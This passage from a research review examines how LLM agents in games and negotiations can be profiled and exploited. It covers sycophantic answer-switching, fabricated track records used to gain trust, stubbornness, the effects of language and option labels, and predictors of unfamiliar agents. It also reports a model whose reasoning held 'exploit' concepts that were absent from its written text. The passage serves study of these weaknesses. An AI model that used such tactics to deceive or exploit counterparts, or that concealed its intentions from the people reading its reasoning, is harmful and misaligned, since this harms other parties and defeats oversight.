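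The labels make the distinction that Guo and colleagues draw look clearer than it is. A model may give the same answer 100 times and still reasonably take a request to reconsider as a hint that it was wrong, so switching at H = 0 isn't necessarily an attempt to please. Guo and colleagues also counted switches whether or not the first answer was correct. The switch rate therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses by yielding, since some switches replace one wrong answer with another.

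How much a model yields also depends on the suggestion and its source. Models switched more often when they already found the suggested option plausible, and generally also when the tester attributed it to experts, such as a panel of senior economists. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the expert label mainly increased switching when the model was certain. For GPT-5.4, the expert label changed only how switching rose with uncertainty.

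An agent's track record may influence models more than its professional title. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models an argument from another agent and varied the description of that agent. Describing its track record as strong instead of poor multiplied the odds that a model would prefer its answer by 1.8 to 6.7, depending on the model. Describing it as a professor instead of a member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.01 to 2.2. All three models gave a professor with a poor record less weight than an agent with no description. Here too, the models saw only a claim, so an agent could lie about its record. It could also build a real record by giving good advice on small matters and then mislead its counterpart on an important matter, although Batra and colleagues didn't test this.

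The three models also gave extra weight to responses presented as their own, which can make a model stubborn. When Batra and colleagues labeled another agent's response as the model's own earlier one, without changing the text, the odds that the model would give the answer in that response rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.7.

### Stubbornness in consensus games

The clearest measurements of stubbornness come from *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*. In each of its games, 36 copies of one model were connected in a network and chose red or blue in every round. Half preferred red and half preferred blue. If all 36 chose the same color within 50 rounds, those that preferred it got £0.20 and the rest got £0.15. Otherwise, none of them got anything. In most games, each agent could see only its own choices and its neighbors'.

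The researchers counted the stubborn moves in each game, those in which an agent's color differed from that of most of its neighbors, and divided by the number of rounds. Across all the games, those with more stubborn moves per round reached consensus less often (correlation of −0.44).

Two problems weaken this correlation as evidence. When a network reaches consensus, no agent differs from its neighbors, so the count of stubborn moves partly reflects the outcome it is supposed to explain. The correlation also pools seven models that differed in other ways. The most successful model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, made the fewest stubborn moves but also sent more informative messages about what was happening elsewhere in the network.

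The differences between models are more striking than the correlation. In a network with a few well-connected hubs and no messages, agents running ChatGPT 5.6-sol agreed in 28 of 30 games, while agents running the six open-weight models agreed in 1 of 180. Agents running Qwen 2.5 32B kept their preferred color until almost all their neighbors had chosen the other one. In one set of 30 games, agents running Qwen 2.5 72B never changed color.

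In Guo and colleagues' medical test, this same model, Qwen 2.5 32B, switched answers nearly half the time when it was certain. An agent that had watched it back down on a diagnosis and expected the same in a consensus game would have been wrong. The two tests differ in many ways, and it may matter that the games gave the model a preference of its own to defend.

In these games, an agent that secures agreement by giving way earns £0.15. An agent that holds out earns £0.20 if the others come around and nothing if they refuse, so holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that they will come around is above 75 percent. An agent that knew its neighbors always follow the majority might have reason to be that confident, but two stubborn agents that reasoned this way would both earn nothing.

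Holding out can also help the whole group. If every agent follows its neighbors, the network can get stuck in red and blue clusters where each agent agrees with those nearby. This may be why ChatGPT 5.6-sol's agents never reached consensus in a network of tight four-agent clusters when they couldn't send messages. An agent that broke with its neighbors might have ended the deadlock. When the agents could message their neighbors, they reached consensus in 18 of 30 games.

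Stubbornness protects an agent from pressure in a two-party sale. The bicycle seller that answers every offer with "$80" cannot fall for a false claim about the market, but it loses the sale if the claim is true. A stubborn buyer is easier to exploit. If it has decided $80 is fair and ignores evidence that the market price has fallen to $50, a seller that notices can keep charging $80.

### Language and the order of names

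Changes that don't affect a game's rules can still affect how models play it. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play a public goods game in English and Vietnamese. In each of ten rounds, three agents each decided whether to put 10 points into a shared pool, which was then multiplied by a fixed factor and divided equally among them. If the factor is 2, each agent gains 10 points when all three contribute, but a lone contributor gets back only 6.7 of its 10 points.

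The agents contributed more often in English. Among agents instructed to be cooperative, the gap between the two languages reached 29 percentage points. GPT-4o showed the widest gap, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both languages. If such a gap carried over to trade, a seller might be able to get its counterpart to concede more by choosing the language of the negotiation.

An exploiter would first have to know which language to choose, and the evidence on that conflicts. Huynh and colleagues studied repeated prisoner's dilemma games in several languages. They trained a classifier to recognize four standard strategies, such as always defecting and tit for tat, and applied it to the models' moves. The main text of their paper reports that constant defection was most common with Arabic and Vietnamese prompts. The appendix reports that constant defection was most common in English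 and constant cooperation was most common in Vietnamese. Both accounts find that language matters, but an exploiter could not use either with confidence.

Being named first in the prompt also made an agent more likely to defect throughout, while the agent named second was more likely to cooperate or to respond to what the other did. Huynh and colleagues suggest that models may read being named first as a sign of higher status, but didn't test this.

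A separate experiment multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by 0.1 or 10, which doesn't change which move is best. But GPT-4o became more selfish as the payoffs shrank, and Mistral Large tended to do the opposite. Some of these shifts may reflect misunderstandings rather than preferences. In games played in Vietnamese with the smallest payoffs, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the numbers and pursued the outcomes it was supposed to avoid.

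All three models are old. The games also always labeled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", so a model that favored the first option would have looked uncooperative. This could distort the overall defection rate, though it doesn't readily explain why the first-named player defected more than the second.

### Strategic profiles of different models

Affonso avoided the labeling problem by randomizing the names and order of the options. His comparison of how models play games is the broadest so far, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The models played similarly in games of pure competition or coordination. In games that reward cooperation, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Knowing a model's developer was more useful for predicting its cooperation rate than knowing its size or generation.

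These two extremes aren't strictly comparable, because Claude Opus 4.6 played only scripted opponents, while GPT-5 Nano also played other models. But the difference in opponents probably doesn't explain the gap, because GPT-5 Nano hardly responded to what its opponents did. It cooperated 2.1 percent of the time after the other player cooperated and 1.0 percent of the time after the other player defected.

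An exploiter could use such a profile in the final rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 percent of the time in round 10. It cooperated only 4.5 percent of the time after the other player had defected.

With the payoffs used earlier, the best response to Gemini is to defect in round 9. This earns 5 points instead of 3 if Gemini cooperates, and there is no later cooperation to lose. Defecting against Claude in round 9 gains at most 2 points but cuts the chance that Claude cooperates in round 10 from 57 to 4.5 percent. A player that defects in round 10 earns 4 more points if Claude cooperates, so the lower chance reduces its round 10 score by about 2.1 points on average. The loss is probably larger for a player that has cooperated throughout, so that player should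 wait until round 10 to defect.

A player that defected in round 9 against Gemini and in round 10 against Claude, because of what it had learned about each, would be exploiting them in the full sense. Unless it already knew which model it faced, it would have to tell them apart. After the player cooperates, Claude cooperates in the next round 92.8 percent of the time and Gemini 77.5 percent, so seven cooperative replies in a row raise the odds that the opponent is Claude rather than Gemini from 1:1 to only 3.5:1. Claude is easier to distinguish from GPT-5 Nano, since a single cooperative reply raises the odds that the opponent is Claude from 1:1 to 44:1.

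A model's behavior in one kind of game may not predict its behavior in another. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma didn't demand less in bargaining games. A buyer that learned its counterpart was a reliable partner would still know little about what price the counterpart would accept.

### Updates and new instructions

Some profiles last from one version of a model to the next. The four larger Claude models that Affonso tested, Sonnet and Opus in versions 4.5 and 4.6, all cooperated between 69.0 and 71.5 percent of the time, so knowing a 4.5 model's rate would have given a good estimate of its successor's.

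Other profiles changed greatly between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent in GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5 percent in 2.5 and 56.8 percent in 3. These smaller models all took the same tests, so different opponents don't explain the shifts. An agent that had learned to rely on GPT-4o Mini's cooperation would have been badly wrong about GPT-5 Mini, and it could not have predicted the change from the model's name.

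A model's behavior can change with its instructions. When Huynh and colleagues gave agents in the public goods game a one-line instruction to be selfish, the differences between the three models nearly disappeared. GPT-4o stopped contributing entirely, Mistral Large contributed about 1 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 Haiku about 2 percent. Affonso planned to vary the models' personalities, goals and cover stories but didn't do so at scale, so it remains unclear how much of each profile in his larger comparison would survive those changes.

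A model's name therefore gives an exploiter only a useful starting guess about how a counterpart will behave, and the guess is less reliable if the counterpart's owner may have written new instructions. Observations of the deployed agent are a better guide, but they go out of date when the owner changes the instructions or switches to a new model, and the owner may not tell other agents about either change.

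### Limits of the measurements

Most of the tests of conformity and sycophancy use multiple-choice questions, which make changes of answer easy to count. But a negotiator rarely has to choose between its own answer and one alternative. It can ask for proof, offer a little more or change the subject. An agent that would never switch answers on a multiple-choice test might still raise its offer $5 at a time until it had paid far too much.

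The exchanges are also short. Soffer and colleagues' models replied once, and Guo and colleagues' models received a single suggestion. Neither experiment shows whether a model that resists one contradiction will resist repeated ones. The games last longer, at ten rounds, but players only choose between two options and cannot argue.

None of these experiments includes an agent trying to profit from the habit. Soffer and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish a scripted message from a live one with the same text, which justifies using scripts for a single reply. But a live agent can change its next message when the first one fails. Wang and Mannby list fixed and replayed messages as controls but report no comparison with a live agent. Guo and colleagues found that plausible suggestions work better, which gives some reason to expect that an agent able to tailor its messages would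 do more damage than a script.

The damage may also be smaller in practice than in these tests, which gave the models little sign that the other participants wanted them to be wrong. A purchasing agent may discount what a seller tells it because the seller wants a higher price.

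## Games against scripted opponents

Researchers have mostly used simple games, such as rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma, to test whether language models can exploit the habits of a scripted opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, some recent models learn simple scripts faster than people do, but they do much worse when the script also learns from their moves. In other games, models often fail to act on information they seem to have.

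### Fifteen bots in rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots. The models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and open-weight GPT OSS 120B. Each model played each bot 20 times, so each made 90,000 moves. The researchers compared these with 129,087 moves that 411 people had made against the same bots in an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability.

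Before each move, the model received the rules and the full history of the game in a fresh conversation. It couldn't carry over a conclusion from the previous round, so it had to find the pattern again every time.

Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time. Two cycled through the three moves, one in each direction. One was the copier from the theory section, which repeats the player's last move, and another played the move that would have beaten the player's last move. Two harder bots reacted to results. One of them repeated its move after a win, switched after a loss to the move that beats the one it had just played, and switched after a tie to the move that loses to the one it had just played. The hardest bot reacted both to the result and to how it had changed its move the time before, so a player had nine cases to learn.

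People and models all won far more than a third of rounds against the simpler bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, probably because they found the rules sooner. By the end of the games, people were winning about as often as these three models. Against the two bots that reacted to results, people and GPT OSS 120B stayed close to chance, while the other three models did better. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the hardest fixed bot, even though each of its nine cases would come up about 33 times in 300 rounds if all were equally common.

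GPT OSS 120B won less often as the games went on. Wang and colleagues suspect that it can't combine the information a long history gives about an opponent.

The three stronger models were exploiting the bots in the full sense, because they won more as the evidence grew and the play that beats one bot loses to another. Suppose a bot that cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors has just played Rock. It will play Paper next, so the player should choose Scissors. If the bot cycles the other way, it will play Scissors next, so the player should choose Rock, which would lose to the first bot. A player that beats both bots must therefore have learned something about each.

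### Programs that imitate the players

Because win rates don't show how the players found the patterns, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeatedly changing and selecting them, to write programs that predict each player's next move. The first program gave each move a probability of one third. At each step, a language model was given some earlier programs with their scores and proposed a change. The system then fitted the new program's adjustable numbers to some of the recorded games and scored the program on its simplicity and on how well it predicted moves in other games. For each player, the researchers picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

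All the chosen programs keep two kinds of table. A value table records how well each move has worked. An opponent table counts the opponent's past moves, and the program uses these counts to predict the opponent's next move and favor the best response.

| Player | What the opponent table counts | Size of opponent table | Size of value table |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often the opponent makes each move | 3 | 27 |
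| GPT OSS 120B | How often the opponent makes each move | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | Each move, given the opponent's previous move | 9 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | Each move, given the opponent's previous two moves | 27 | 27 |

The 27-entry value tables store a separate value for each move after each combination of the two players' previous moves. GPT OSS 120B's program stores one value per move, regardless of the previous moves.

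Wang and colleagues attribute the stronger models' higher win rates to their larger opponent tables, but the programs give some reason to doubt this. The opponent tables record only the opponent's own moves, so they directly reveal a bot that cycles but not one that copies the player or reacts to winning. The larger value tables can reveal those other bots, because the two players' last moves determine who won. The program for people has a value table of the same size.

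Another difference, which may matter more, is that the programs for Gemini and GPT-5.1 update the values of all three moves after each round, using what the two unplayed moves would have earned. The program for people updates only the move played, which would explain why people took longer to reach similar win rates. None of the programs combines the last result with the opponent's earlier change of move, which fits the general failure against the hardest fixed bot.

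Wang and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about what the players were doing. The programs fit the data, but a model could make the same moves without keeping anything like these tables. The fit is also loose. The program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.49, where random guessing scores 0.33 and perfect prediction scores 1. The program for people describes an average over hundreds of players, some of whom may have played in a more sophisticated way.

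A program that predicts a player's moves could also serve as an opponent's model of that player. The program for any one of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 also predicted the other two well once Wang and colleagues had refitted its parameters. An exploiter that had studied one of these models would therefore have a head start on the other two. The researchers didn't try using the programs to beat the models.

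### Bots that learn back

The other eight bots counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next one and always played the move that beats it. The simplest tracked only whether the player tended to repeat a move or shift in one direction around the cycle. The hardest tracked those shifts separately for each combination of the last result and the player's previous shift.

Win rates were generally lower against these bots. Gemini and GPT-5.1 won only slightly more than a third of rounds against the two hardest bots, and people and GPT OSS 120B won less than a third. Random play wins a third of rounds on average against any opponent, so these two bots, both simple counting programs, had learned GPT OSS 120B's habits and exploited them.

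The counting bots can also be beaten. Suppose a player has usually followed Paper with Rock and has just played Paper. The bot expects Rock and plays Paper, so the player should choose Scissors. A player that kept the same counts could predict nearly all of the bot's moves, though the models had no tools for counting.

This requires level-2 reasoning, but the evolved programs all describe level-1 players, which predict the opponent from its past behavior and ignore the possibility that it is predicting them. The counting bots are also level 1, so a level-1 player doesn't reason more deeply than they do. When the player changes its moves to exploit a pattern in a bot's play, the bot's counts change and the pattern stops holding.

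### Older models and changed strategies

Language models were much worse at exploiting scripted opponents a few years ago. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, tested three OpenAI models in ten-round games against opponents that repeated one move, cycled, copied the player or favored one move 70 percent of the time. GPT-3 played close to chance even against the opponent that never changed its move. GPT-3.5 did significantly better against that opponent, although Wang and colleagues later described both models as no better than random. GPT-4 recognized some patterns, and its confidence grew as the game went on. Fan and colleagues still concluded that the models missed many simple patterns.

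The difference between the two experiments isn't all due to better models, because a player sees far less of its opponent's play in ten rounds than in 300. But ten rounds should be enough to spot an opponent that never changes its move, so a lack of evidence doesn't explain GPT-3's failure against one.

An exploiter also has to notice when an opponent's habits change, for example because its owner has switched to a new model. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies. In a separate test, they changed the opponent's strategy partway through a game. Their best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover, and people took 5.4.

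If those figures held generally, an exploiter would lose little when its counterpart changed. But the evidence for them is poor. Singh and colleagues recruited only ten people and don't name the models. They also write in their introduction that models adapted more slowly than people, while their results table shows the reverse.

The reported payoff of 4.01 is also too high for the reported cooperation rate. With the tournament's rewards, a cooperative move earns at most 3 points and a defection at most 5. A player that cooperates 66.8 percent of the time, as the model reportedly did after the switch, can therefore average at most 3.66 points a round. Unless the payoff covers different rounds or uses another scale, one of the two numbers is wrong.

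### From observation to belief to action

A model may play badly against a predictable opponent because it missed the pattern, or because it found the pattern but chose the wrong move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines the internals of three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) to separate these failures.

In the simplest game, the model repeatedly chooses action A or B against an opponent that picks A with some fixed probability. The prompt states the payoffs and lists all past moves. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical formula, to estimate this probability from the model's internal activity just before it answers. They call this estimate the model's internal belief. They also asked the model what the opponent's strategy was.

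The first link is from what the model observes to what it believes. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answers for four of five kinds of hidden fact, which were drawn from these games, a form of poker and a word game. Beliefs were weaker when the inference took more steps. When the model had to tell which of two known strategies an opponent was using, the probe was right more than 75 percent of the time for the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65 percent when each type of opponent used one strategy in red rounds and another in blue rounds, where guessing would give 50 percent.

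Beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence. Sobotka and colleagues compared each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires. For the internal beliefs, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the simple games. The probe recovered the opponent's first and most recent moves more easily than those in the middle. The researchers suggest that an opponent could try to exploit this by cooperating at first, defecting in the middle and cooperating again near the end, but they didn't test it.

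The second link is from belief to action, where the models missed most of the gain their beliefs made possible. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama 3.1 70B scored 34. A player that calculated the best response to Llama's internal belief would have scored about 97.5. Across the three models, this calculation would have improved the payoff in about 95 percent of games.

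The 95 percent figure makes the result look worse than it is, because the comparison uses the probabilities the model gave to both actions, and even a small chance of choosing the worse one counts as a loss. Llama's score of 34 better indicates how much was at stake.

It is also unclear how much of the failure comes from misjudging the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all games drawn this way, one action earns more points whatever the opponent does. In the printed sample prompt, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent's action, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs rather than misjudged its opponent.

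Part of the problem was Llama's bias toward the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best response. Relabeling the actions showed that the bias followed the letter, not the position in the list. Adding the internal belief to the prompt reduced the bias but didn't reliably increase payoffs.

Llama could also play well without an accurate belief about its opponent. In one version, the two possible opponents had different payoffs, and Llama had to infer from these how each would play. The probe identified the opponent's type poorly, yet Llama chose the best response 94 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which payoffs improve while forecasts stay poor.

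These open-weight models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Sobotka and colleagues repeated some tests on newer commercial models, using stated beliefs because the models' internal activity isn't accessible. In 8.5 percent of two-action games and 28.1 percent of three-action games, GPT-5.4 mini would have increased its payoff by best responding to its own stated belief. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before they answered, mostly lost the letter bias, and their updating deteriorated more slowly.

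Better models and written reasoning therefore seem to close much of the gap in the easiest games. But adding a third action reopened it for GPT-5.4 mini, and bargainers have far more than three actions because they can name any price and give any reason for it.

### Reasoning about an opponent

Written reasoning lets us follow a belief as it forms. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, in 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier examples. The model saw only the last ten rounds, and the prompt gave a 70 percent chance that the game would continue after each round.

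The model played against five scripts: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that chooses at random, tit for tat, and a "grim" player that cooperates until the model defects once and then always defects. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence and had it choose the opponent's type and its own next move from a list. The table compares its answers before any reasoning with its answers after the full reasoning.

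| Opponent | Correct type, before | Correct type, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

In the first row, the opponent always cooperates, and the model's average probability of defecting over the last ten rounds was 98 percent. This looks like textbook exploitation, in which the model learns its opponent's behavior and takes advantage of it.

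But the model ended up defecting against nearly every opponent. Over the same rounds, its probability of defecting was 93 percent against the random and grim players and 73 percent against tit for tat. An agent that defected in every round regardless of its opponent would have done about as well against the cooperator. The lower figure for tit for tat suggests some adaptation, but it is still far too high against an opponent that rewards cooperation.

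Against tit for tat, reasoning made the model's play worse. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where it settled on the wrong opponent type, it had held the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Tirapongprasert and colleagues see this as the model talking itself out of a correct belief. That figure may overstate the effect, because the model already answered "tit for tat" in about half of rounds before reasoning, and an answer that keeps changing over dozens of sentences will often be right at some point. Still, the model expressed less doubt as the games went on, whether or not it was right.

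Some of the mistakes were unavoidable from the evidence, because tit for tat, the grim player and the constant defector look identical after ten rounds of mutual defection. The model could have tested for tit for tat by cooperating twice in a row, since tit for tat would return the first cooperative move in the next round. If the opponent keeps defecting, the model loses at most 2 points. If the opponent is tit for tat, the model loses 1 point at first and then gains 2 points in every round that follows. Given a 70 percent chance of each further round, the test raises the model's expected score when the chance of facing tit for tat is above about 32 percent.

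Tirapongprasert and colleagues also looked for signs that the model was considering exploitation or punishment, using a method that estimates from its internal activity which words it is becoming more likely to write. They divided each piece of reasoning into 40 parts. Words such as "exploit" and "exploited" were among the top candidates in 25 percent of parts against the random player and 23 percent against the constant cooperator, but only 14 percent against the constant defector, which cannot be exploited. Words about punishment and retaliation were more common against the random player, tit for tat and the grim player (68 to 74 percent) than against the two scripts that always made the same move (56 and 59 percent).

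Words related to being taken advantage of appeared mainly near the start of the reasoning. In about 74 percent of rounds, words from the "exploit" group appeared in the internal readout but never in the written text. If the readout is accurate, someone reading only the model's written reasoning would usually have missed the idea of exploitation.

The readout doesn't show who is exploiting whom, because the same group of words covers both directions. The threshold is also low, since a word counts if it is among the top 20 candidates at any point in that part of the text. Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't test whether suppressing these concepts changes how the model plays, so the words may accompany its decisions without influencing them.

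### Opponents built to be beaten

The scripts in these experiments were far easier to exploit than a real counterpart. All 15 rock-paper-scissors bots were exploitable by design, and each kept the same method for 300 rounds. A buyer's agent that sees six messages from a seller has much less behavior to learn from, and it can't assume that the seller has a fixed, exploitable method.

Real models can behave about as regularly as these scripted bots, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it returned cooperation in Affonso's games. But even an ideal learner can need hundreds of rounds to identify a weaker habit, so a model could pass every test here and still miss such a habit.

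A script's moves are also easy to interpret. In rock-paper-scissors, the player knows what the opponent chose, and only a few rules could explain the choice. In a negotiation, a seller that drops its price may have a habit of conceding, or it may have a deadline or a better offer from its supplier. Telling these explanations apart is a large part of learning a negotiator's habits, but rock-paper-scissors doesn't test that skill.

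The instructions also helped. Wang and colleagues told the models to consider the opponent's strategy, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues told theirs to think about what the opponent was likely to do. A purchasing agent told to buy a printer for less than $200 might never look for a pattern in the seller's behavior.

The counting bots are the most like a live opponent because they respond to what the player does, and the best models had the least success against them. Wang and colleagues collected those games in late 2025, so newer models may do better. But even these bots only count moves. Another language model could recognize that it was being exploited, change its strategy and set a trap. Neither experiment included a language model as an opponent.

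## Tests of predicting and diagnosing an unfamiliar model

Unlike a scripted opponent that follows one rule, a real agent may combine a language model with private instructions, ordinary code and fallback rules, none of which its counterpart can see. Researchers have tested how much another system can learn about such an agent from a few encounters. A statistical model that already had data on many other agents predicted new ones fairly well, and did better than a large language model asked directly for a prediction. AI systems that searched models for planted habits found some easily, missed others and sometimes mistook one habit for another.

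### Predicting an agent from its past games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) ran the most direct test of prediction in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*. They used agents that students had built for a university hackathon in December 2025, where 34 teams competed for a $2,000 prize. Every team used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite but added its own instructions, code and fallback rules. The researchers counted each version a team submitted as a separate agent, which gave 91 agents, some of them closely related.

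The agents played two games, sending a message in ordinary English with each offer. In the bargaining game, two agents took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, which could lose value with each round of delay. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of one item. The predictor had to forecast whether an agent would accept the current offer and, if the agent was making the next offer, what that offer would be.

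The predictor learned about agents in general from a tournament among 13 language models from six companies. The agents in that tournament all had the same instructions and differed only in their underlying model. The students' agents differed in almost everything else, so knowing how one company's model differs from another's was little help. For each student agent, the predictor also got up to 16 of that agent's past games.

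Shapira and colleagues recorded each decision as a row in a table. The columns gave the state of the game (such as the round, the current offer and earlier offers), a numerical summary of the conversation, a marker for the agent, and the decision it made. The table held up to 3,000 decisions by the 13 models, followed by those from the new agent's past games. TabPFN, a model designed for tables, used the completed rows to predict the missing decision in a new row, without retraining. If the new agent had accepted low offers that most others refused, the marker let TabPFN treat this as a habit of that agent.

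The researchers then added columns from a second source, a small language model they call the observer. It has 1 billion to 2 billion parameters and reads the public state of the game and the conversation, but not the agent's past games. They asked it what the agent would do, threw away its answer and kept its hidden state, the numbers inside the model as it processes the text. The hidden state led to better predictions than the observer's answers did, which matches what Sobotka and colleagues found with their probes in simple games.

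Shapira and colleagues scored the accept-or-reject forecasts by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the predictor gave a random offer the agent accepted a higher probability of acceptance than a random offer it rejected. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the scores after 16 past games.

| Predictor | Bargaining | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN with game details and conversation | 0.791 | 0.803 |
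| TabPFN with the best observer added | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.770 | 0.785 |

The observer raised the predictor's score by 4 to 5 points, where a point is 0.01. With the observer, the predictor correctly ranked about 83 out of 100 random pairs of accepted and rejected bargaining offers, up from 79. The observer also cut the typical error in forecasting the next bargaining offer by 14 percent, from $552 to $473 on a $10,000 split. It did not clearly improve forecasts of negotiation offers, which the game details already predicted well.

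Seeing an individual agent's past games helped the predictor more in bargaining than in negotiation. In bargaining, the best score rose from 0.67 with no past games to 0.83 with 16. In negotiation, one version of the predictor scored 0.81 with no past games and 0.85 with 16. Most of its skill in negotiation came from the rules of the game and the behavior of other agents, so a buyer that used it would mainly exploit what sellers have in common.

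Gemini's direct forecasts were especially poor for amounts of money. In bargaining, they were typically worse than guessing the agent's average offer every time, even after 16 games. With no past games, its accept-or-reject forecasts in negotiation were no better than chance. But the comparison with TabPFN wasn't equal, because TabPFN had thousands of decisions by other agents to draw on and Gemini had only the past games of the agent in question. The Gemini model tested is also old, and an agent that can write code could build a table-based predictor for itself.

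Sixteen games provide far more evidence than a single sale. A wholesaler's agent that negotiated weekly with the same purchasing agent would have that much evidence in under four months, provided the purchasing agent's owner didn't change its instructions.

### Trying out models against an unknown opponent

A company could also skip prediction, try several of its own models against an opponent and keep using whichever does best. In October 2026, Mammadli and colleagues tested this approach with ten open-weight models and five games.

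They first measured how each model plays. In the game of Chicken, each player either dares or swerves. A player does best by daring while the other swerves, but if both dare, both get the worst result. IBM's Granite 4.1 8B dared in 96 percent of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions never did. The best response is therefore to dare against the 3B and 30B versions and nearly always to swerve against the 8B. An opponent that knew only that it faced a Granite model couldn't tell which to do.

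A model's family was a better predictor of its behavior in Cournot duopoly, a game in which two firms each choose how much to produce and a larger total lowers the price for both. The Qwen and Llama models competed aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models held back.

Each selector, the program that picks a model for every round, then played 300 rounds against one fixed opponent model whose identity it was not given. Its score for each round was the average of two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the payoff and one for how little the chosen model cost to run.

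The best selector was a Thompson sampler, a standard method for choosing among options whose value is unknown. It works as follows.

1. For each model, it keeps an estimate of the average score and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Together these form a bell curve, which is wide if the model has played only a few rounds.
2. Before each round, it draws one random number from each model's curve.
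3. It plays the model with the highest number.
4. It uses the resulting score to update that model's estimate, and the curve becomes narrower.

Suppose one model has averaged 0.70 over 50 rounds and another has averaged 0.60 over two. The second model's curve is so wide that the number drawn from it will sometimes be higher, and the sampler will then try that model again. If the model keeps scoring badly, its curve narrows around a low value and the sampler rarely picks it again.

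Mammadli and colleagues compared the sampler with a selector based on Llama 3.3 70B that chose a model after reading a description of the game and a log of past rounds. The table gives average scores, multiplied by 100. The last column gives the scores of a selector that knew the opponent's identity and used the model with the best earlier results against that opponent.

| Game | Thompson sampler | Language-model selector | Best single model | Choice based on the opponent's identity |
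|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 85.1 | 61.0 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| Colonel Blotto (dividing troops among battlefields) | 71.2 | 46.9 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Cournot duopoly | 47.7 | 26.9 | 72.6 | 80.7 |
| Stag Hunt (a risky joint hunt or a safe solo one) | 76.1 | 46.6 | 90.9 | 92.2 |
| Vickrey auction (the winner pays the second-highest bid) | 74.8 | 54.4 | 85.8 | 86.7 |

The sampler beat the language-model selector in every game, but much of the difference is the cost of consulting a 70-billion-parameter model in every round. Without that cost, their payoffs were almost the same in Colonel Blotto, and the selector's was higher in Stag Hunt, 87.0 against 78.0. The sampler won most clearly in Cournot duopoly, where its payoff was more than twice the selector's.

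The sampler never beat the best single model because it used some rounds to try out weak models. Using the best model from the start avoids this, but requires knowing which one it is. In four of the games, the best model was Mistral Nemo 12B, which is very cheap to run.

The last two columns help separate exploitation from general strength. In Chicken, Stag Hunt and the Vickrey auction, choosing a model based on the opponent's identity scored only about one point more than using the best single model against everybody. In Colonel Blotto it scored slightly less, which can happen because the best choice in earlier rounds may not be the best in new ones. Cournot duopoly was the only game where knowing the opponent helped much, adding about eight points. A score that gave less weight to cost might show larger differences, since one cheap model would have less of an advantage.

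In another test, the selectors played Cournot duopoly against each other, so the opponent's behavior could shift from round to round. Two versions of the sampler gradually forget old results, which should help against a changing opponent, but they scored 65.9 and 63.1, lower than the plain version's 72.4.

### Are stronger models easier to predict?

An agent whose decisions all follow from one underlying belief should be easier to predict than one whose decisions change whenever someone rephrases the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026) found in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that more capable models are more consistent in this way.

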